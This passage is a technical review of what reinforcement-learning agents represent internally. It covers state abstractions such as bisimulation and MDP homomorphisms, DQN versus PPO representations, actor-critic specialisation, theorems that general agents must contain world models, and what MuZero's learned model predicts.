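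Wijmans and colleagues also ran a transfer test that does not depend on a similarity measure. They froze an encoder trained on A and trained a new policy that used it to find the objects in B. The new agent reached a good level of reward in fewer rounds of training than an agent trained from scratch, so the encoder had kept enough information to find objects it was never trained to find. The researchers gave the policy only about 20% of the network's 1.7 million parameters, because a larger policy could have learned the task even with a frozen, untrained encoder.

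Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, combined parts of different fully trained agents. They split agents trained on a driving game just after the convolutional layers that process the image, then attached the first part of one agent to the second part of another. When the two agents differed only in their seed, the combined agent scored 175 on average. It scored 822 with an affine map inserted between the parts, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant. The researchers fitted the map to pairs of images showing the same moment of the game and did no further training.

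Such a map even connected an encoder from the standard game to a controller trained to drive slowly, scoring 764, compared with 148 without the map. Mapped agents performed about as well as intact ones in the driving game but much worse in a lunar-landing game, where Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small mismatches are enough to cause a crash.

In the driving game, separately trained encoders hold much the same usable information in different coordinates. The agents converge in this sense, but only in the early part of the network. An untrained encoder would be a useful baseline, since convolutional layers can preserve much of an image without any training. Larger differences are likely in the later layers, where the network uses visual information to choose an action.

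### Three ways to treat two situations as the same

In those later layers, agents can differ in which situations they treat as alike. To make this precise, researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor γ. Three definitions of "alike" are important here, and a two-by-two grid is enough to distinguish them.

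The robot starts in the bottom-left square, and the goal is the top-right square. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The robot can move up, right, down or left, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The table gives the result of each action, followed by the action's value. The value is the total future reward, discounted with γ = 0.9, if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

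| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | top left, 0.9 | bottom right, 0.9 | stays, 0.81 | stays, 0.81 |
| Bottom right | goal, 1 | stays, 0.9 | stays, 0.9 | bottom left, 0.81 |
| Top left | stays, 0.9 | goal, 1 | bottom left, 0.81 | stays, 0.9 |

**Bisimulation** is the strictest definition. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are also bisimilar. For example, if the wallpaper in a corridor affects nothing, the same square seen with two different wallpapers is two bisimilar states. In the grid, no two squares are bisimilar. For instance, moving up earns 1 from the bottom right square but nothing from the top left.

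An **MDP homomorphism** also allows the actions to be relabelled. As *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) explains, it maps the original task onto a smaller one. A function σ assigns each state to a state of the smaller task, and a function $\alpha_s$ does the same for the actions available in state *s*. Rewards and transitions have to match:

$$\bar R(\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

$$\bar T(\sigma(s')\mid\sigma(s),\alpha_s(a)) = \sum_{s'':\,\sigma(s'')=\sigma(s')} T(s''\mid s,a)$$

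*R* is the reward, *T* is the probability of reaching the next state, and the bars mark the smaller task. The second equation adds up the probabilities of all the original states that the mapping merges into one.

Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps the bottom-right and top-left squares. It also swaps up with right and down with left. Each action in the bottom-right square then has a counterpart in the top-left square:

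- Up from the bottom right reaches the goal, as does right from the top left.
- Right from the bottom right hits a wall, as does up from the top left.
- Down from the bottom right hits a wall, as does left from the top left.
- Left from the bottom right returns to the start, as does down from the top left.

The start is its own mirror image. Moving up from it leads to the top left square and moving right leads to the bottom right square, and these two squares are mirror images of each other. All the conditions hold, so the two corner squares merge and the grid becomes a corridor of three squares: the start, a square next to the goal, and the goal. Translating the best policy for the corridor back to the grid, called lifting, gives a best policy for the grid.

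**Policy symmetry** groups states that have the same best action, regardless of what follows from it. The start has two equally good actions. If the policy goes up from there, the start is grouped with the bottom-right square, where the best action is also "up". The top-left square is separate because its best action is "right". The homomorphism instead pairs the bottom-right square with the top-left one.

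The table also suggests why an agent that learns values might favour the homomorphism. The bottom-right and top-left squares have the same four values in a different order, so a network can share most of the calculation between them. It cannot merge the two squares completely, because its outputs must still assign the 1 to a different action in each.

Grouping states by action alone can cause problems when the task changes. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five ways of grouping states, from bisimulation, which preserves the whole model of the task, to grouping by best action. If an agent works out a new policy over the groups, the best policy it finds is also optimal in the original task for every method except grouping by best action.

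In one example, each state in a grid world consists of a horizontal coordinate, a vertical coordinate, a colour and a counter. The best action in the original world depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so grouping states by their best action discards everything else. Planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy in other versions of the world. Keeping both coordinates avoids this problem and also preserves the value of the best action.

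### Two algorithms in one labyrinth

DQN (deep Q-network) is a value-based algorithm. Its network estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ for each action, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After an action that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, training moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy-gradient algorithm. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of actions that turn out better than expected, as estimated by a learned value function.

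In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari video games, with largely the same architecture. Agents trained by gradient-based methods, including DQN, gave more weight to the current frame than to earlier ones. Agents trained by evolutionary methods, which keep random changes that raise the score, showed no such preference. But in the submarine game Seaquest, agents trained by one value-based method visited different game states from those trained by a policy-gradient method and an evolutionary method. This makes the algorithms difficult to compare, because a difference in representation could reflect what the agents had experienced.

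A later experiment avoided much of this difficulty by testing DQN and PPO on every state of one labyrinth that branches like a tree. The experimenters gave both algorithms the same image encoder, four actions and a reward of 1 at the goal, and both learned optimal routes. For each layer, they subtracted the average representation and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of states, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then tested whether pairs that are equivalent under the homomorphism, or that share a best action, were more similar than pairs in general.

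In this maze, only 2.4% of state pairs are equivalent under the homomorphism, whereas 30% share a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent.

In DQN's later layers, equivalent states were more similar than average, while states with the same best action were close to average. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns appeared before performance peaked, so they are not just a result of continued training after the maze was solved.

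Shared actions alone cannot explain the similarities in PPO's network. If they did, equivalent pairs would be more similar than average, because 62% of them share an action, compared with 30% of all pairs. Their excess similarity would be nearly half that of same-action pairs. In fact, their similarity was near the average, so something else, perhaps position in the maze, must make PPO represent equivalent states less similarly. DQN's result does not raise this problem, because grouping states purely by equivalence would hardly affect the average similarity of same-action pairs, few of which are equivalent.

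DQN and PPO also learn from different data. PPO uses data collected by its current policy (on-policy data), while DQN reuses stored experience from earlier versions of itself. To separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective, the experimenters added Deep SARSA, which learns action values as DQN does but from on-policy data. Deep SARSA moves its estimate towards the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the best action available. If the source of the data caused the difference between DQN and PPO, Deep SARSA should resemble PPO. It resembled DQN instead, grouping equivalent states and only weakly grouping states by action.

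This is good evidence that the training objective matters more than the use of stored data. However, the experimenters ran the SARSA test in a smaller maze, where they retrained DQN and PPO for comparison. They also gave SARSA extra reward based on distance to the goal to speed up its learning. Equivalent squares are equally far from the goal, so this reward may itself have led the network to group them.

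Learning a value function also can't by itself produce the homomorphism grouping. In the labyrinth, PPO's policy and value function shared an encoder, and even the layers specific to the value function grouped states by action. One difference is that DQN and SARSA estimate a value for every action, while PPO's value function estimates one value per state. Training a PPO value function with its own encoder in the same labyrinth would show whether the policy's influence on the shared encoder explains the grouping.

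*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes a policy-gradient algorithm designed to learn a homomorphism together with the policy, and to use the resulting smaller task to improve the policy. The labyrinth result is therefore about what standard PPO tends to learn, and other policy-gradient methods may differ.

### Beyond the labyrinth

The experimenters repeated the comparison on two tasks with a mirror symmetry. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and reflecting the scene swaps left and right. For 500 random states, both algorithms gave similar representations to states in which the agent chose the same action, but only DQN represented mirror-image states more similarly than random pairs of states. In the video game Pong, which the agents play from images, DQN showed only a slight mirror effect. PPO grouped states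 by action only in its last layers, most clearly in those that output the policy.

If DQN represents the symmetry of a game, it might adapt faster to another game with a similar symmetry. The experimenters trained DQN and PPO agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another for 20 million. Prior training raised DQN's average score in five of the six pairings, though in one by only 0.01 points. It raised PPO's average score in one of the six.

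These results fit the prediction but support it only weakly. Each condition had only three runs, and many of the changes were smaller than the standard deviations. DQN's largest change was a loss of 5.89 points when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. The experimenters attribute this to the change from a left-right symmetry to a top-bottom one, but DQN gained 0.91 points when it moved from Breakout to Pong, which involves the same change. When training on the first game lasted 200 million steps, transfer was mostly neutral or negative. A stronger test would be to train PPO with an additional objective that rewards homomorphism grouping and check whether its transfer improves.

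The experimenters also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a smaller version of the maze as text. They recorded its representation of each starting position when it had to find the goal. States with the same best action had similar representations however the prompt described the maze. Equivalent states were clearly more similar than other states at the same depth only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters, not when it listed the connections in random order.

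The drawing shows the maze's structure, so the model may be picking up the layout of the text rather than working out the symmetry. Either way, this language model could match DQN or only PPO, depending on the prompt.

### The actor and the critic

One agent can also contain two different representations. Many algorithms, including PPO, have an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The actor and critic can share an encoder or each have their own. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared both designs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels.

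An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one shows how an actor and a critic can need different representations. The actor needs to represent only whether the current part is defective, which gives no information about the next part if defects are independent. If every correct decision earns 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of acting perfectly is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with three parts left, 1.9 with two, and 1 with one. The critic can therefore ignore defects and just count the remaining parts. A policy that received only this count could not tell good parts from defective ones.

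Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained networks specialise in this way by estimating mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another and is zero if the two are independent. The table shows how each quantity changed for PPO when the actor and critic had separate encoders instead of a shared one.

| What the representation reveals | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
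| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor almost completely loses the information that connects one moment with the next, while the critic gains a great deal of it. The critic also retains more information about the particular level, because the future reward depends on what remains in that level. For the actor, such information carries a risk of memorisation. Garcin and colleagues prove that the expected gap between an agent's reward on its training levels and on new ones is at most

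$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, *D* is a constant that depends on the range of possible values, and $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information that the actor's representation carries about the level.

The actor's 37% gain in value information is surprising, since with separate encoders nothing trains it to predict value. The gain came from the experience the agent collected, which contained more information about value, while the fraction of that information the actor extracted did not change significantly. The critic influences the actor's updates, and therefore the actions that generate the training data, so even separate networks are not independent.

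A PPO agent with two separate encoders also outperformed a shared-encoder agent with four times as many parameters. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports a related problem in agents built on transformers, the architecture of most language models. When the actor and critic both updated a shared transformer, their training signals conflicted and performance collapsed. Training was stable when each had its own transformer, or when only the actor updated the shared one.

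These results complicate the view, described in Echchahed and Castro's survey, that a good representation for control places states of similar value close together. When Garcin and colleagues added an objective that arranges the actor's representation by differences in value, performance generally fell. For the same reason, world models trained to predict only reward and value might suit a critic better than an actor.

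The result of comparing a reward-trained agent with a predictive model could therefore depend on whether the actor or the critic is used. A network that predicts the next frame has to represent how one moment leads to the next, and the separate critic represents this much more than the actor does. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) found that a reward-trained network differed most from networks trained on the same images with or without labels. Another algorithm, or another part of the agent, might have given a different result.

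## Whether reward alone makes an agent model its world

An agent trained on reward never has to output a prediction of what its world will do next, and researchers disagree about whether it learns to predict this anyway. Some argue that acting well across many tasks requires a good internal model, so the agent acquires one as it learns to act. Others argue that training on reward preserves only the information the policy needs, and that a faithful model has to come from training on prediction. The blind navigation agents fit either view, because they built maps when trained on reward, but the maps were selective.

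Some agents, such as the game-playing program MuZero, plan with a learned world model by design. The dispute is about agents without such a component. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that these agents don't need a model, because the world is its own best model and they can keep sensing it. A recent theorem contradicts this for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

### The general-agents theorem

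Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's policy contains enough information to calculate how its environment responds to actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it observes the state directly. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far as inputs, and always chooses the same action for the same inputs.

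The simplest goals specify a state or action and whether it must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Compound goals chain simple ones in a fixed order or allow a choice between chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a set sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

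The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal 90% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate of each transition probability. If the true probability is *p*, the error is at most

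$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or masters longer goals. Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. At a depth of 101, the bound allows an error of 0.0045 for a transition with probability 0.001, so even an agent with δ = 0 may treat that transition as impossible.

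### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

In a variant of the earlier corridor example, the robot vacuum cleaner's wheels slip, and reaching the charger no longer ends the run. When the robot tries to move right from the second square, it reaches the third with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is. An experimenter wants to recover this probability without looking inside the network.

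The experimenter gives the robot a compound goal that involves ten attempts at this move, with the robot returning to the second square whenever it leaves. The robot can achieve the goal in two ways. It can start by moving right, in which case at most *k* of the ten attempts must succeed, or start by moving left, in which case more than *k* must succeed. The opening move has no effect on the wheels, so it is simply a bet on the number of successes. That number follows a binomial distribution:

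| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

As the experimenter raises *k*, a perfect agent switches from left to right at *k* = 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at *k* = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

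The switching point is less certain for an imperfect agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. It cannot switch at 5, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt adds two sub-goals to the opening move. At that depth, the theorem's bound on the estimate's error is about 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for this one.

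Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. The agent only needs to be competent at bets of this kind, which are a small fraction of all possible goals.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At the greatest goal depth, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of random movement and 0.031 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had estimated from the random movements, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but does not test whether reward produces one.

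### Agents outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to an agent with only immediate goals. To reach a given square at the next step, the robot only has to identify which action is most likely to take it there, not how likely that action is to succeed. It would choose "right" over "left" whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no limits on the transition probabilities. If all actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal, so the agent's preference for "right" doesn't show that "right" works better. Each transition probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. But longer goals make the agent compare different numbers of successes, so the size of the probability affects its choice.

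The theorem also excludes many reward-trained agents because they have only one task. The corridor robot that always goes right never has to make a choice that depends on how often its wheels slip. The blind navigation agents receive a different destination in each run, but "eventually reach this point" is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. Their maps most likely arise because it is difficult to find an efficient route through an unfamiliar house.

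The theorem also starts from what an agent can do, however it was trained, so it applies equally to agents trained by reward, behavioural cloning or prediction. Reward would force an agent to encode a world model if the agent had to achieve long and varied goals to earn it, and if training succeeded. The theorem doesn't guarantee a world model in an agent rewarded for a single task.

### What a probe might find

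Even an agent that meets all the assumptions may have no internal representation from which a probe can read the transition probabilities. In the example, the experimenter inferred the 0.7 by comparing the agent's "left" or "right" answers to different questions. A look-up table that listed the best opening move for every goal would pass the same test, although the number 0.7 would appear nowhere in it.

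Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations across all goals taken together. However, a probe reads the activations for one situation, usually under one goal, and the network may need only a yes-or-no answer in that case. A network with far fewer parameters than there are goals probably has to compute its answers from some shared estimate, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

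Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. Conversely, an agent could have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and a probe might then find knowledge that the agent's choices do not reveal.

### Hidden states and randomised choices

Real agents often choose randomly between actions and cannot observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.

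For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can bet on either three successful moves in a row or a single slip. The chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so a perfect agent bets on the three successes. If the first option is instead four successes in a row, its chance is only 0.24, so the agent bets on the slip. These two choices alone show that the probability of a successful move is between 0.68 and 0.72.

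The extension to hidden states holds even for an agent that receives the same observation everywhere. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can do no better than wander at random after its opening bet, and will eventually make all the required attempts. It still has to know the odds to choose the better bet. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if slow solutions counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

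*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead considers what an agent has to remember. Suppose two rooms look identical to a robot's camera, but the robot could tell them apart by remembering how it got there. Turning left leads to the charger 90% of the time in one room and 10% of the time in the other, and the robot has to bet on whether a left turn will reach the charger. If its memory is the same in both rooms, it must bet the same way in both, and it wins half the time on average. A robot that distinguishes the rooms wins 90% of the time, so failing to distinguish them lowers the success rate by 44%.

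In general, Nayebi proves that the average proportion lost is at least

$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

Here γ is how far the probabilities lie above or below a half (0.4 in the example), and *q* is how often the agent meets a bet on which it has merged two situations that call for opposite answers. An agent that rarely loses must therefore keep such situations apart in memory. Unlike Richens and colleagues' theorem, which requires good performance on every goal, this one requires it only on average over the bets.

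Nayebi's result supports both sides of the dispute. To succeed, the agent must model whatever its tasks depend on, but it need not remember differences that no task tests.

Nayebi also derives a form of convergence. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memory states must correspond one-to-one. This is weaker than the convergence in the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the correspondence need not preserve distances. Two agents could match in this way and still have a low nearest-neighbour overlap or CKA. The result also does not cover agents that remember extra details, as most large networks probably do.

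### Models that are accurate only at bottlenecks

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent stays within one failure rate on every goal. This becomes harder as goals get longer. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete one sub-goal has only 37% of the best policy's chance of completing 100 of them in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *World Models in Pieces*, that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal.

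They therefore examine one transition at a time. Many tasks depend on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, and an agent can succeed with a poor model of everything else. For each transition, their procedure gives the agent a series of choices between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* attempts. If the choices are consistent with the true probability, given a failure rate δ below a half, the procedure certifies the transition. The estimate for a certified transition then has an error of at most

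$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)}+\delta\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))\right)$$

In one comparison at *n* = 100, this bound was 0.67 percentage points, while Richens and colleagues' bound was 5.31. The advantage holds only for small δ and moderate *n*, because longer tests shrink the first term but not the second.

Lu and colleagues illustrated the difference in a maze with 625 states. The agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions.

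The procedure requires the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, to certify that transition. It therefore selects transitions where the agent's choices match reality, which explains some of the accuracy at certified transitions. The maze agent also planned its routes with an explicit, incomplete model, which, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, was not produced by reward.

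Outside certified transitions, an agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its environment. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumed the agent was competent could therefore infer the wrong dynamics.

### An engine with a known hidden state

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) examines encoders directly instead of inferring a model from behaviour. It uses TurboSens, a simulator of a turbofan, the type of jet engine found on most airliners. The agent receives noisy sensor readings under several operating conditions and can maintain the engine. The simulator hides the engine's true condition from the agent but gives it to the experimenters, so they can check what an encoder has recovered.

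The hidden condition has two parts, wear and fouling. Wear is the engine's underlying deterioration, which drifts slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear, and the agent's maintenance clears it from time to time.

The study compares an encoder trained by reward, using PPO, with one trained by self-supervised prediction. The second is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which learns to predict the representation of missing or future input instead of the raw input. The PPO encoder tracked fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded wear. The JEPA encoder recovered wear better but was invariant to fouling.

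The PPO result fits the view that training on reward preserves only what the policy needs. The JEPA result contradicts the other half of that view, that training on prediction yields a faithful model. Each encoder recovered part of the engine's condition better than the other did, so the PPO encoder is not simply a poorer version of the JEPA encoder.

The JEPA may have favoured wear because it changes slowly and is therefore easy to predict, whereas fouling changes abruptly with maintenance. *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models* (Toso et al., 2026) treats such slow features as a problem for planning. Its modified world model was consistently more robust to them, with a representation up to ten times smaller than an earlier model's. In the turbofan, however, wear is what an engineer would most want to know about, so whether a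 preference for slow features helps depends on the task.

The study also combines the two methods by training the encoder once with the JEPA, freezing it, and then training a PPO policy on top for each task. On the simulator's default reward, this combination matched PPO trained end to end, where reward trains the encoder and policy together, and it recovered the wear better. The match is surprising if the policy has to react to fouling and the frozen encoder leaves it out. Perhaps the encoder keeps enough information about fouling for the policy to use, or perhaps the default reward depends on fouling less than the PPO encoder suggests.

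A comparison of two training methods in one simulator cannot settle whether reward alone makes an agent model its world. PPO may also be a special case, since in the labyrinth described earlier it organised its representation differently from value-based algorithms. The separate critics that Garcin and colleagues trained kept information that the actors lost, so a critic with its own encoder might well track wear if wear affects future reward. A different reward could also change the result. By Nayebi's argument, an agent rewarded for predicting the engine's remaining life would have to represent wear to do well.

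### When prediction leaves out what control needs

Whether a predictive objective keeps the information an agent needs depends on what it predicts. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as sufficient if it merges two states only when each action has the same value in both. This must hold for every possible reward because the encoder is trained before the task is specified. As with the state groupings described earlier, two states can't be merged just because they share a best action.

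They compare three objectives, each of which maximises a mutual information *I*, calculated here as a reduction in uncertainty. $Z_t$ is the representation at time *t* and $A_t$ is the action.

| Objective | What it maximises | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t,A_t)$ | Yes |
| State-only information | $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t)$ | No |
| Inverse information | $I(A_t;\,Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$ | No |

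Forward information measures how well the current representation and action together predict the next representation. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a representation that maximises it also keeps all the state's information about future reward, and therefore about the value of every action. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the data cover all states, and that training finds the true maximum. At most some of these conditions hold for the turbofan, since its true state is hidden.

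A drawback of sufficiency is that the representation also keeps predictable details that are irrelevant to the task, such as buildings beside the road. Better prediction also does not always improve control. In one test in *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026), which of two wind estimators was preferable depended on whether a calibration error affected only the estimator or was shared more widely in the system.

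State-only information leaves out the action, and a version of Rakelly and colleagues' four-state counterexample shows why this matters. A car drives around a ring road with stops at north, east, south and west. At each stop it faces the centre, then turns left or right to reach a neighbouring stop. A left turn leads east from the north stop but west from the south stop.

Suppose the training data come from a driver who turns at random. From either north or south, the next stop is then east or west with equal probability. Without the action, north and south predict the future equally well, so an encoder can merge them at no cost. The calculation, in bits, is as follows:

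| | Four separate stops | North and south merged |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next representation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty remaining once the current representation is known | 1 | 0.5 |
| **State-only information** | **1** | **1** |
| Uncertainty remaining once the turn is also known | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Forward information** | **2** | **1** |

Merging the stops reduces both kinds of uncertainty in the state-only objective by the same amount, so the objective stays at its maximum. Forward information drops by half. This loss matters when the car has to go east, because which way it should turn depends on whether it is at the north or the south stop. In Rakelly and colleagues' own counterexample, planning with the merged representation earned a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy.

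Inverse information has a different weakness. It trains an encoder to capture which action led from one state to the next, so the encoder can ignore anything the agent does not control. Rakelly (2022), in an article also titled *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, gives the example of a car approaching a traffic light. The car's movement shows whether it stopped or went, so the encoder can leave out the colour of the light. Requiring the encoder to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem, because the reward can be the same at red and green lights before the car acts and differ only afterwards.

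Rakelly and colleagues tested this in a video game in which a paddle has to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on images from random play, froze them, and then trained agents by reward using the encoders' output. The paddle does not control the fruit, so an encoder can meet the inverse objective without representing the fruit. Agents using the inverse encoder learned more slowly and scored lower than agents using the forward encoder. A decoder could locate the fruit accurately from the forward representation but not from the inverse one.

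The gap widened when the researchers replaced the plain background with randomly generated coloured circles. An agent trained end to end by reward then made no progress. An encoder that tracked the fruit and ignored the circles would have earned more reward, but the agent never learned one. An agent could, however, learn to play using the representation from the forward encoder, which was trained without any reward.

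## What learned world models represent

An agent with a world model makes explicit predictions that researchers can check against what happens. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation that captures part of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. This section covers only models that predict the result of an action, and these differ in which aspects of the result they predict.

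A model like MuZero, which predicts reward, value and policy, could ignore the wallpaper in the vacuum cleaner's corridor. IRIS and DIAMOND predict the next image, so they would have to represent the wallpaper. DINO-WM predicts the features that a frozen vision encoder will compute from the next image, so it would have to represent whatever those features capture about the wallpaper.

### MuZero and value equivalence

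MuZero consists of three networks. An encoder turns the observation into a hidden state. A dynamics network predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and an action. A prediction network estimates the policy and the value from any hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero searches possible sequences of actions by applying the dynamics network repeatedly, without producing an image of the future. Training runs the model forward for a few steps along recorded play and adjusts the networks to improve their predictions of rewards, values and policies.

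Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define what such a model has to get right. For a chosen set of policies Π, a model is properly value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi\in\Pi$$

Here $v_\pi(s)$ is the true value of following policy π from state *s*, and $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ is the value calculated with the model. A value-equivalent model of the corridor could predict that the wallpaper turns green at every step, because no policy's value depends on the wallpaper.

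An earlier, stricter definition requires correct one-step forecasts of any function of the state. One such function is 1 if the wallpaper is green and 0 otherwise, so the model has to predict the wallpaper too. If the requirement covers all policies and all functions, only a perfect model satisfies it.

Grimm and colleagues prove that a model meeting the looser definition is enough for good control. If a model is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on a model's error by this definition.

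The proof requires Π to contain every deterministic policy. Suppose Π contains only "always go right", and the model wrongly predicts that moving left from the far end of the corridor leads straight to the charger. The model still gives the correct values for going right (0.81, 0.9 and 1), so it is value equivalent for that policy. But a planner using this model would assign a value of 1 to moving left at the far end, and would keep driving the robot into the wall.

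### How MuZero's predictions go wrong

MuZero's standard training never compares the hidden state that the model predicts for a future moment with the one that the encoder computes when that moment arrives. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the consequences in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They plotted the same journey twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the model predict the later hidden states. Across experiments, the two paths repeatedly lay in different regions of the hidden space.

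The encodings of real observations preserved most of the task's structure. In the hidden space, they formed a bent and stretched version of the two-dimensional grid of the car's true positions and velocities. States with similar values lay close together, while neighbouring states in the original grid lay far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. Training on reward, value and policy had therefore recovered much of the state but arranged it according to the task.

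Drift between predicted and encoded states is not necessarily an error, because a model could use different regions for imagined and observed states and still predict the right rewards in both. De Vries and colleagues' agents still solved MountainCar when they received a real observation only every ten steps. Penalizing drift sped up learning in MountainCar but had no clear benefit in CartPole, the pole-balancing task.

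A more direct test is whether the model predicts reward correctly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 20 to 30 agents on each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned in the real environment. The predictions were nearly exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own policy and within the five or ten steps covered in training. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated its data.

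The errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early versions of the model were also very inaccurate in evaluating the better policies that the agent adopted later. A search with such a model may therefore miss a better policy.

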